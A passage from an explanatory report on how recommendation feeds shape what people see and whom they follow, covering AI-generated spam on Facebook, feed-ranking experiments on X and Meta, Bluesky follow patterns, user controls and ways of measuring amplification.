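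In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images typically showed log cabins, children with cakes they had supposedly baked, or Jesus. One picture of Jesus as a crab drew 209,000 reactions. An AI-generated image of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters thought the images were real and praised AI-generated children for their paintings. Some Pages sent people to websites full of ads, and others tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details.

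Facebook showed these images to people who did not follow the Pages. DiResta and Goldstein both saw more of them in their own feeds after they began looking, and two colleagues had seen them before starting any such research. In the same years, a growing share of Facebook views went to posts from sources the viewer was not connected to. The researchers suspect that recommendations drove part of the Pages' success, but Facebook does not publish how many of a post's views came from non-followers.

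Their evidence also shows that spammers still wanted followers. The Pages had a median of 81,000 followers, and 50 had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject. One belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers before somebody hijacked it, renamed it "Life Nature" and filled it with AI images. It gained over 300,000 followers within days, though at least part of that gain looks fake. A large following makes a Page look trustworthy and gives its posts an initial audience.

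Follow lists did not reliably keep such material out either. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, in The Next Web, reports that in January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on inauthentic content. If most of those subscribers were real, millions of people had chosen to follow these channels.

Payment schemes add to the incentive. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop" (careless, mass-produced AI content), reports that TikTok's creator programme pays largely for videos that spread widely. A Facebook vice-president has said that the company treats such posts like any others, so a user who likes one, perhaps believing it is real, will get more of them.

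### How much of the feed is AI-generated

Published figures for the share of AI-generated content range from under 1% to well over half. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing counted videos by hand on new accounts. Cui's *Scrolling through ghosts* (2026) reported results from a tool made by GPTZero, which sells AI detectors.

| Date | What the figure counts | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
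| April 2024 | TikTok posts labelled as AI-generated | 0.5% | Steel and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First 500 videos on one new TikTok account | 59% | Kapwing |
| 2026 report | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account | 21% | Kapwing |
| July to December 2026 | Social media posts scanned by GPTZero's tool | Over 18% | Cui |
| July to December 2026 | LinkedIn posts scanned by the same tool | 42% | Cui |

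The lowest figure is probably too low even for its date. It counts only posts that TikTok or the author labelled, and Steel and colleagues found others that were unlabelled. Labelling is still patchy. When Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, the platforms correctly labelled only 169.

Kapwing's 59% figure describes what TikTok shows a user it has no data on. Someone who skips these low-quality videos should soon see fewer. The figure also comes from a single account and depends on Kapwing's judgement of what is low in quality, and the heading above it gives the share as one in three. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, also checked 10,742 videos under popular tags. It classed 57.4% of children's videos as low quality, but under 2% of those for fitness, music and fashion, so two users of the same app could see very different amounts.

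GPTZero's figures cover only the posts its tool happened to scan, and detectors make mistakes. The figures also include many posts by people the reader follows. If a LinkedIn user asks a chatbot to polish an announcement, that post counts towards the 42%, even though his colleagues chose to hear from him.

Large numbers can also mislead when they aren't compared with how much people post. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, a total Kapwing calls "staggering". Steel and colleagues estimated that users created 269 million posts a day in 2024, so 1.3 billion is about five days' worth.

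For a while, Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had a public feed of only AI-generated videos. *Measured from the feed* (2026) recorded 3.3 million videos there over 54 days between February and April 2026. That is about 61,000 a day, or one for every 4,400 posts on TikTok at its 2024 rate. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website shortly afterwards. One closure is weak evidence of whether people want such feeds, since generating video is expensive and a company may have other uses for its computers.

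### Whether culture still needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture has served people tolerably well, without anyone planning it, partly because it could not exist without them. A song or a custom lasted only if people made it, liked it enough to pass it on and could live with the results. If AI systems can make and spread culture more cheaply, that dependence weakens. People can still refuse to watch or buy, but companies that need less of their work have less reason to listen to them. Companies that already pursue something other than what people want, such as time spent on an app, can use AI to pursue it harder.

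Recommended feeds have, however, so far drawn more people into making things. Penn State reports that about 78% of people who commented on political TikTok videos had uploaded videos themselves, compared with 18% of commenters on YouTube. AI may help draw people in too. *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to put themselves into the content. YouTube commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result, but an AI-generated video may still have a person behind it, since even on Sora people typed the prompts.

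The argument applies better to the selection of what spreads. Every trial still needs human viewers, and a video that nobody watches won't spread. But a friend who reshared a post decided that other people should see it, while a test viewer only has to keep watching. Culture in these feeds still depends on what people do, but less on what they would recommend.

Creators have also lost some of their bargaining power. When Jenner and others objected to Instagram's recommended videos in July 2022, the company cut back on them within days. Mosseri said he expected the share to grow again once the recommendations improved, and Reels has since taken up much more of people's time on the app. Mignano predicted that platforms would eventually generate posts themselves, after which they would no longer need to placate creators. Platforms still depend on people for most of what they show, at least outside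 the categories where Kapwing found AI in the majority.

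## How recommendations change whom people follow

A user may have found some of the accounts they follow because the platform suggested them or because a recommended post led to them. Their follow list then reflects partly what they want and partly what a model recommended.

### Suggested friends

Platforms recommended people long before they filled feeds with strangers' posts. Facebook introduced "People You May Know" on 26 March 2008. In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer (2016) estimated its effect using records of friendships among users in New Orleans. They fitted separate trends to the days before and after the launch, then measured the gap between them at the launch date. The number of new friendships per day nearly doubled. Each new friendship also completed 63% more triangles on average, where a triangle is three people who are all friends with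 one another.

Many of these people probably knew each other already. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis of the same data, in which about 60% of the extra friendships were between people who could have connected more than six months earlier. The suggestion was useful to someone who had lost touch with a classmate.

Twitter launched a similar feature, Who to Follow, on 30 July 2010. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) found that users made about 7.7 million new follows a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million in the four weeks after, a rise of about 22%. The researchers counted only follows that still existed in August 2011, so the extra follows had lasted about a year.

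After Twitter began suggesting accounts to follow, every group of users gained followers faster, but the most popular gained most. Twitter mainly suggested accounts followed by the people a user already followed. Someone with twice as many followers turns up about twice as often among these accounts, so the suggestions should raise everybody's following by roughly the same percentage each day. That would be a bigger change for popular accounts, because they had been growing more slowly in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%.

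Suppose suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to the daily follower growth of both large and small accounts. Growth rises from 0.10% to 0.15% for the large accounts, a 50% increase, and from 0.30% to 0.35% for the small ones, a 17% increase. In practice, accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before, and most accounts with under 10,000 gained them about 15% faster. In data from 2015, users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion to follow a very popular account.

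The network as a whole changed only slightly. The share of new follows that went to accounts with over 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%, and the share in which the other person followed back fell from 38% to 36%. The study compares one month with the next, so it can't show how many of the extra follows people would have made later anyway.

On Flickr and Tumblr, recommended ties were more diverse and less tilted towards popular accounts than the ones users formed by themselves, according to research reviewed in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The review also covers LinkedIn, where suggesting more distant contacts helped people pass on job opportunities, and an internal IBM network, where employees accepted suggestions of friends' friends more often than any other kind but then used those ties the least. A button that makes it easy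 to add acquaintances may similarly have helped to produce the "stale" friend lists that a Meta executive complained about in 2022, by leaving people with many ties they rarely use.

A randomised test supports the claim that suggestions shape networks. Su, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, varied which accounts a platform suggested to new users when they joined. The groups ended up with differently structured networks but stayed on the platform at about the same rate, so a company that tracked only retention would have missed the change in users' networks.

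### Turning X's ranking on and off

Recommended posts can indirectly change whom people follow. If Ben likes a stranger's post in X's For You feed and follows the author, the author's posts will also appear in his chronological feed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how X's ranked feed affects people's opinions and whom they follow. The researchers did this without X's cooperation, since any user could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were using the default ranked feed, and the rest had switched to the chronological one.

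The researchers assigned each person to one of the two feeds at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys at the start and the end. About 85% said they used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

This produced two experiments. The first involved 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, some of whom turned ranking on. The second involved 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, some of whom turned ranking off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not.

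| Outcome after seven weeks | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
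| Followed at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Each of the first five differences in the "on" column is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sixth could be, as could every difference in the "off" column. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching ranking off moved it only 0.02 in the same direction. That second estimate comes from the larger group, and its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out a move of 0.12 back.

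Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would have seen in each feed.

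| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's ranking favoured conservative posts, but this effect was modest compared with the loss of more than half the posts from news organisations. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably in large part because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

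### Whether the new follows explain the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people who try the ranked feed follow some of the accounts it shows them, and keep following them. People who began the experiment on the ranked feed had already followed activists this way. When they switched to the chronological feed, they still saw those activists' posts, so the switch was unlikely to change their opinions much.

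The researchers have good evidence for the first step, but it comes from few people. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, they could check the follow lists of only 556. A difference of 3.7 points in a group of about 280 is roughly ten people, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0 points. The new activist accounts were almost all conservative, and the number of liberal accounts or news outlets people followed did not clearly change.

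The extension provided further evidence by recording what people would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. People who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts there than the other group, a difference of 9.0 percentage points. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way at the start. Because the chronological feed contains no recommendations, the difference has to come from changes in whom people followed.

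It is less certain that the follows last, because nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The evidence comes from people who had used the ranked feed before the study and then went seven weeks without it. They ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as those who had kept it.

No one has yet tested whether the lasting follows are what make the changes in opinion last. People who change their minds about the war in Ukraine may keep their new opinions regardless of whom they follow. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older than the rest, and more likely to have degrees and to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. A direct test would switch ranking on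 for a group of users, switch it off again, and then remove the new follows for a random half of those users.

As indirect support, the researchers cite a 2018 experiment in which political polarisation fell among people who deactivated Facebook. The result fits their explanation because leaving a platform removes the posts of followed accounts as well as recommended ones. But leaving also removes arguments with relatives, group discussions and everything else on the site. The University of St. Gallen's press summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), states that the lasting follows explain the asymmetry, whereas the paper claims only that they help to explain it.

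The political direction of the results probably depends on what people were posting on X in 2023 and what its owner wanted. X has since replaced the ranking system. The finding that people follow accounts they come across in a ranked feed seems more likely to hold elsewhere, though Gauthier and colleagues call for tests on other platforms.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the best-known experiment on feed ranking had found no political effects. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes that experiment, in which Facebook and Instagram gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. The experiment was part of the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics that tested the removal of reshares.

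Participants with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the apps than those with the ordinary ranked feed. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that the ranked group spent 73% more time than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of the lost time went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists increases of about two hours on TikTok and nearly six on YouTube over the whole study.

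The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

| On Facebook | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Share from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | – | Up by more than two-thirds |
| Uncivil content | – | Down by almost half |

The ranked feed showed people more from both political sides, and less from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Switching to newest-first order made the content more polite but less reliable. After three months, people using the two feeds did not differ detectably in polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation.

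This result resembles the "off" half of the X experiment. In both studies, people who had long used a ranked feed switched to a chronological one, and their politics stayed the same. Facebook's participants also kept the friends, groups and Pages they had collected while using the ranked feed. If a feed affects people's politics mainly by changing whom they follow, the 2020 experiment began too late to detect that effect.

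Other limits may bias the results in the same direction. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking affected what those friends saw and shared. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment could not measure changes in what people write. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts would then appear in chronological feeds too.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

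Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. These emergency changes, which Meta called "break glass" measures, took effect during the experiment and altered the ranked feed that served as its comparison group.

In September 2024, a group of social scientists wrote to the journal *Science* about Meta's emergency "break glass" measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Their letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that the measures had reduced misinformation in Facebook's ranked feed. They warned that readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

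The criticism matters most for the figure on untrustworthy sources. Suppose that such sources normally supply 4% of posts in the ranked feed and 5% in the chronological one. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, the chronological feed will appear to have 67% more of this material than the ranked feed, rather than the usual 25% more. These percentages are invented and don't estimate the actual distortion. The random assignment still gives a fair comparison with the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but the result is a poorer guide to the feed it runs in an ordinary year.

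This problem could also affect the finding on attitudes, though less. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, switching it off removed less harm than it would have at another time. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that removing most untrustworthy content in the same election season did not measurably change attitudes. So a difference in misinformation between the two feeds, whatever its size, is unlikely to have hidden a large change in people's politics over those few months.

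In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, an answer to two of the project's researchers, the critics also object that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. They argue that academics who rely on a platform's data and classifications make their results harder for others to check. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that dependence, but as a result they had a much smaller sample and had to rely on most participants to report which feed they had used.

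### Adding strangers and changing the order

When a user moves from a chronological feed to For You, two things change at once. X adds posts by strangers, and it reorders everything, which pushes some followed accounts out of sight. The four possible feeds look like this:

| | Followed accounts only | Strangers' posts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | X's Following feed | Every new post on the platform |
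| Ranked | Roughly, Facebook's ordinary feed in 2020 | X's For You feed |

The X experiment compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, so it measures both changes together. The 2020 experiment falls mostly in the left-hand column. In mid-2021, friends, groups and Pages still supplied about nine in ten views in Facebook's US Feed, so ranking there mainly meant reordering posts from sources people had already chosen. Strangers' posts may therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the lasting effect of earlier follows or differences between the platforms may also contribute.

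Recommendations probably change whom people follow mostly by adding strangers' posts to the feed. Reordering posts from accounts that users already follow has less effect, because users can't newly follow those accounts. It could still introduce them to a few people by giving more prominence to posts those accounts have reshared.

Changes in opinion are harder to assign to one cause. The drop in news posts, for example, combines both changes. Posts from a news outlet that Ben follows may rank too low for him to see, or strangers' posts may take their place. Gauthier and colleagues note that reordering alone can affect political feelings. They cite another study on X, which used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's ranked feeds and changed how those people felt about the other party.

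A cleaner test would give everyone a ranked feed and add strangers' posts for a random half. Meta has run similar experiments, withholding Reels from some users, but the published results are about time spent and visits. Meta could presumably check whether people with Reels went on to follow different accounts.

### How follow lists grow without a ranked feed

People also discover new accounts without a predictive model, so some of the change in a follow list would happen anyway. Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter with a chronological default feed, gives an idea of how much. In *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) studied 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023.

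| Whose post the user reacted to | Share of reactions |
|---|---|
| Someone the user already followed | 62.3% |
| Someone whose post a followed account had passed on | 12.2% |
| Someone else, followed by an account the user followed | 18.3% |
| Someone further away | 7.2% |

About three-quarters of reactions went to posts that could have reached the user through a followed account. The other quarter went to posts that users must have found another way, such as by searching, browsing conversations or choosing one of Bluesky's optional recommended feeds. The study's data don't show which, and they don't include posts that people read without reacting to.

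Failla and colleagues then found that users who reacted to one of these outside authors for the first time followed that author within 30 days in 8.4% of cases. The rate was 11.9% when an account the user followed already followed the author, and 3.3% when the author was further away in the follow network. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how active and well connected the users were. The more distant authors made up about 40% of these first contacts but about 16% of the resulting follows, as calculated from the study's rates.

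A predicted-interest feed can pick authors from anywhere on the platform. If Bluesky's rates applied there, the feed would need between three and four distant contacts to produce as many follows as one nearby contact. It can supply far more than that, and it chooses contacts the user will probably like, so the true rate of follows per distant contact could be higher. Bluesky's figures are correlations from its first months, when the network was small. They suggest that people left to themselves mostly extend their networks to friends of friends, and that a feed of strangers can lead them to follow more distant people.

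### What returning to a chronological feed leaves in place

Suppose X's For You feed shows Ben a post by Dora, who writes about touring bicycles, and he follows her. A month later Dora reposts a route by Eli, and Ben follows him too. If Ben then moves to the chronological feed, he will still see posts by both of them. Even if X deleted every follow that began with a recommended post, Ben would still follow Eli, because he found him through Dora. Ben chose every account in his chronological feed, but he would probably have chosen others if he had never used For You.

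Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of chain in a growing network. Newcomers connect with some strangers and then with some of those strangers' contacts. For a limited period, a recommender suggests new ties to all users, who accept half of them. They compared the result with a network that grew without a recommender, a comparison nobody can make on a real platform.

In the simulation, the longer the recommender ran, the larger the share of newcomers' later ties that depended on recommended ones. That share stayed level after the recommendations stopped, but some effects on the network's structure faded. For instance, when the recommender matched similar people, the two groups became more separate, and after it stopped they moved back towards the level of separation they would have had without it. They would have moved back faster if recommended ties had not led to further ties.

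Other effects grew after the suggestions ended. Suggesting friends of friends at first made the number of ties per person more equal, but the numbers later became much less equal than they would have been without any suggestions. Older members kept the ties they had gained, while newcomers, who became a growing majority, had no such help. This delayed effect shrank when each accepted suggestion replaced an existing tie, so it depends on people rarely removing ties, which is typical of real platforms.

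The effect of recommendations may also depend on when they begin. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) simulated the same recommender starting either early or late in a network's growth. The start time changed how tightly connected the network became by about 10% with 100 simulated users and 6% with 5,000. They regard these effect sizes as illustrations, not forecasts.

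Once Ben follows Dora, Meta's definitions would class her posts as connected content, even if he found her through a recommendation. The connected share of a feed therefore doesn't distinguish accounts people found through recommendations from those they found in other ways. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also miss part of ranking's effect, because earlier recommendations have already shaped both feeds.

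None of this shows that Twitter's network would have been better without recommendations. Su and colleagues doubt that anyone can define what it would have looked like. Users might have turned to published lists of accounts worth following, which would have been the same for everyone and could have favoured celebrities even more than Who to Follow did.

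## What users and outside auditors can inspect and change

Ben can read every name on his follow list and remove the ones he no longer wants. If he unfollows the cycling club, its posts disappear from his chronological feed unless somebody he still follows shares them. He can predict this without knowing how the platform works.

Users can't read the profile behind a predicted-interest feed the way they can read a list of accounts they follow. X's system represents each user as a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. Seeing those numbers would not tell a user why crash videos keep appearing or which number to change to stop them. Platforms have therefore added buttons, explanations and settings meant to connect the profile to things users can understand, and researchers have tested some of them.

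### Telling TikTok to stop

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with sock puppets, which are accounts run by scripted software. They recorded the data that TikTok's app sends back when an account watches or skips videos, then replayed it from new accounts. This gave the new accounts the same viewing history as the first, so later differences in their feeds should come mostly from what each account did next.

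The original account searched for cooking videos and watched 25 of them. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching the cooking videos in full and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of those videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped them all. In a first test of the controls, pairs of copied accounts reacted to further cooking videos in three different ways.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in their feeds |
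|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on accounts with no history of watching cooking videos. The button therefore worked, although some TikTok users have complained that it does nothing. A larger test with 15 runs, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting, gave less consistent results. Marking videos worked better than skipping them in ten runs and about as well in the other five.

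Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts resume watching videos on the topic while their twins kept rejecting them. They counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. Accounts that had skipped videos relapsed in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. Accounts that had used the button relapsed in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

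It can be reasonable for TikTok to resume showing a topic that a user has rejected, because people's interests do return. A user who watches every cooking video that appears gives TikTok a good reason to show more. But someone who marks betting videos "Not Interested" because he is trying to stop gambling needs that instruction to keep working even if he weakens and watches one. Unfollowing a tipster protects him better in a chronological feed, because watching other people's betting posts does not put the tipster back on his follow list.

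But unfollowing works only on sources, and on TikTok the next cooking video will probably come from somebody Ben has never heard of. A button that acts on a whole topic would suit him better there. TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many users don't know it is there.

Their accounts were also more persistent than real users. They rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, 200 videos at a stretch, and had no other interests. A real user who rejects cooking may start watching gardening, which could push the cooking out faster, or may press the button twice and give up. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't think their results refute the complaints. Cutting a topic from 30% of the feed to 16% is a large effect in an experiment, but someone who wanted the topic gone would still see it in about one video in six.

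### The reasons TikTok gives

On a friend-based feed, a line such as "Carl shared this" usually describes how a post arrived. TikTok needs separate software to explain a recommendation because its ranking model produces only predictions. When TikTok announced a tool that tells users why they are seeing a video, Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* called it a good but limited step, with explanations about as vague as the ones platforms give for ads.

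Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared TikTok's explanations for its recommendations with the behaviour of sock puppet accounts, whose every action they knew. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything. Many other explanations also failed to match what the accounts had done. Some reasons appeared every time and had nothing to do with the individual, such as the video being popular in the user's country.

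The generic reasons may well be true, but Ben can't act on them. False reasons are worse, because he might stop commenting on cycling videos to see fewer of them, even though his comments hadn't affected what he was shown. The audit dates from 2024 at the latest, and TikTok may have improved the tool since. Somebody would have to repeat the test to find out, because ordinary users rarely remember their own activity well enough to catch a false explanation.

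### Editable interests and home-made feeds

Instagram now shows users a list of topics that Meta's AI has inferred from their recent activity, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Users can delete topics, add new ones and say what they want to see less of, but they can't ask for fewer ads. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that the company first tested the list on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and has since brought it to the main feed.

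The topic list restores part of what a follow list did, since Ben can read it and correct it. It may even let him express his wishes better, because he can ask for bicycle repair without following a club that also posts about its committee elections. But the topics only summarize his profile, and the ranking may use much more than the summary includes. Instagram says a user's edits help revise his ranking, but that description leaves out how much an edit counts against a month of viewing that contradicts it. Researchers could test this with copied accounts like those in the TikTok study.

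Another approach is to keep the predicted-interest feed and add a simpler one beside it, as X does with its Following tab. Users can tell exactly which accounts supply that feed and can change which ones they follow. But about three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were still using the default ranked feed when the study began.

People neglect other controls too. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether reminders help. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts let users write down what they wanted to see more or less of. For one group, it also asked about their preferences as they scrolled and kept adjusting the feed automatically. A second group had to remember to change their preferences and start each adjustment themselves.

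| Over ten days | With prompts and automatic adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Times the average user refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

On average, people in the second group started fewer than two adjustments each, even though only a fifth of their feed was what they wanted. The study had 15 participants, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the difference in effort is clear. The extension inserted and removed videos itself. It also steered YouTube by simulating the viewing of someone with the tastes the user had described in writing, because the recommender learns from viewing.

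Bluesky goes further and lets anybody write a feed for others to use. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two who build the tools. Most feeds select posts by keyword. One might collect every post with a gardening hashtag, for example, a rule its author can explain in a sentence. Users who dislike the result can complain to the author or switch to another feed.

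The people who make the feeds use such simple rules partly because they lack Bluesky's detailed records of who read or ignored what, and most lack the technical skill to use such records anyway. They work unpaid, and some also pay for servers. Third-party tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, so most of these feeds depended on services that other people ran. Bluesky users can now inspect and replace their feed, but Zhou and colleagues give little reason to think hobbyists could match TikTok at guessing what a stranger will enjoy.

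### Measuring amplification

An outside auditor usually wants to know whether a ranking system favours some kinds of post across millions of feeds, which no single user can see. The standard measure is amplification:

amplification = (views in the ranked feed ÷ views in the chronological feed) − 1

Suppose a platform randomly picks 100,000 users for a ranked feed and another 100,000 for a chronological one. If a cycling club's posts get 3,000 views in the first group and 2,000 in the second, their amplification is 3,000 ÷ 2,000 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Amplification is zero if the posts get equal views in both groups, and negative if they get fewer in the ranked group.

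The best-known use of the measure is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers inside and outside Twitter. When Twitter began to rank its main feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological version. Five years later, this group still had nearly two million accounts active each day. The researchers compared it with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* gives the totals as 11,617,373 users in the chronological group and 46,470,596 in the ranked group. Because the ranked group was four times as large, the researchers compared the proportion of each group that a set of tweets reached, rather than raw counts. They counted a tweet as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

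Ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Efstratiou and colleagues later found the same tilt without using the company's control group. They compared the ranked and chronological feeds of the same real users at the same time.

Such results show that ranking gave one side more exposure, but not why. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies, or a rule in the code may have helped them. Twitter also kept changing its ranking during the experiment, partly in response to the results, so the figures are averages across several ranking systems.

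Zero amplification doesn't make a feed fair, either, because a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. In a group of Twitter users studied in 2023, the most active tenth of the accounts they followed wrote more than half of all the tweets. If ranking shows those accounts less, the formula counts it as negative amplification, even though many readers would welcome the change.

### When there is no chronological feed to compare with

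The formula fails for posts by authors nobody follows. If none of the 200,000 users in the example follows Dora, and ranking shows her post to 500 of them, the calculation is 500 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If one person in the chronological group follows her and sees the post, its amplification is 49,900%. If two people do, it is 24,900%, so one additional reader can halve the result.

Twitter's researchers could avoid this problem because politicians have plenty of followers and the researchers could add up the tweets of a whole party. But the measure becomes less useful as more of the feed comes from strangers, and on TikTok's For You page hardly any post has a natural baseline. An auditor could invent one, but no fact about TikTok would settle which baseline is right. Almost any hit would look hugely amplified compared with a feed of randomly chosen videos, but it might look suppressed compared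 with a chart of the most-watched videos.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, ran into the same limit from the reader's side. They recruited volunteers through French newspapers, radio and online ads, and 463 of them had a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their screens. Collecting real users' feeds in this way is called data donation. The researchers also downloaded what many of the accounts these people followed had published, and compared the two:

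amplification = tweets shown ÷ (tweets published × overall share shown) − 1

If the accounts Ben follows publish 1,000 tweets in a fortnight and he sees 100, he sees 10% of them. If cyclists wrote 200 of the 1,000, he would see 20 of theirs at the same rate. If he sees 30 instead, Twitter has amplified the cyclists by 50%.

Among the accounts people followed, ranking helped the small ones. Tweets by accounts with fewer than 576 followers were amplified by about 98%, while those by accounts with over 110,000 followers lost about 10%. Accounts that seldom tweeted gained even more when they did tweet. This counts in favour of ranking, since a chronological feed would have made many of these people harder to notice among those who tweet more often. Ranking also showed left-leaning participants more from accounts that shared their views, but showed centre-right participants less.

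About 37% of the tweets in these feeds came from accounts the participants did not follow. Bouchaud and colleagues did not calculate amplification for these tweets because they had no neutral baseline, since a follow list doesn't show what a fair selection of tweets from other accounts would look like. Far-right tweets were between 1.9 and 4.2 times as common among them as among tweets from followed accounts, depending on the participant's own politics. Twitter may have promoted the far right to people who had not asked for it, or far-right tweets may have been common on French Twitter and these participants had avoided following the accounts that posted them.

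### A TikTok audit with 323 invented users

Auditors of TikTok have no chronological feed to use as a baseline, so they compare accounts with one another. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this during the last six months of the presidential campaign for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They spent a day playing up to 400 videos from Democratic-aligned channels on some accounts and up to 400 from Republican-aligned channels on others, and skipped this step for a neutral group. They then played whatever the For You page offered each account for six days.

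The 323 successful runs produced 284,093 recommendations. The study used a vote among three language models to label the political stance of the videos that had English transcripts, about 23% of the different videos shown.

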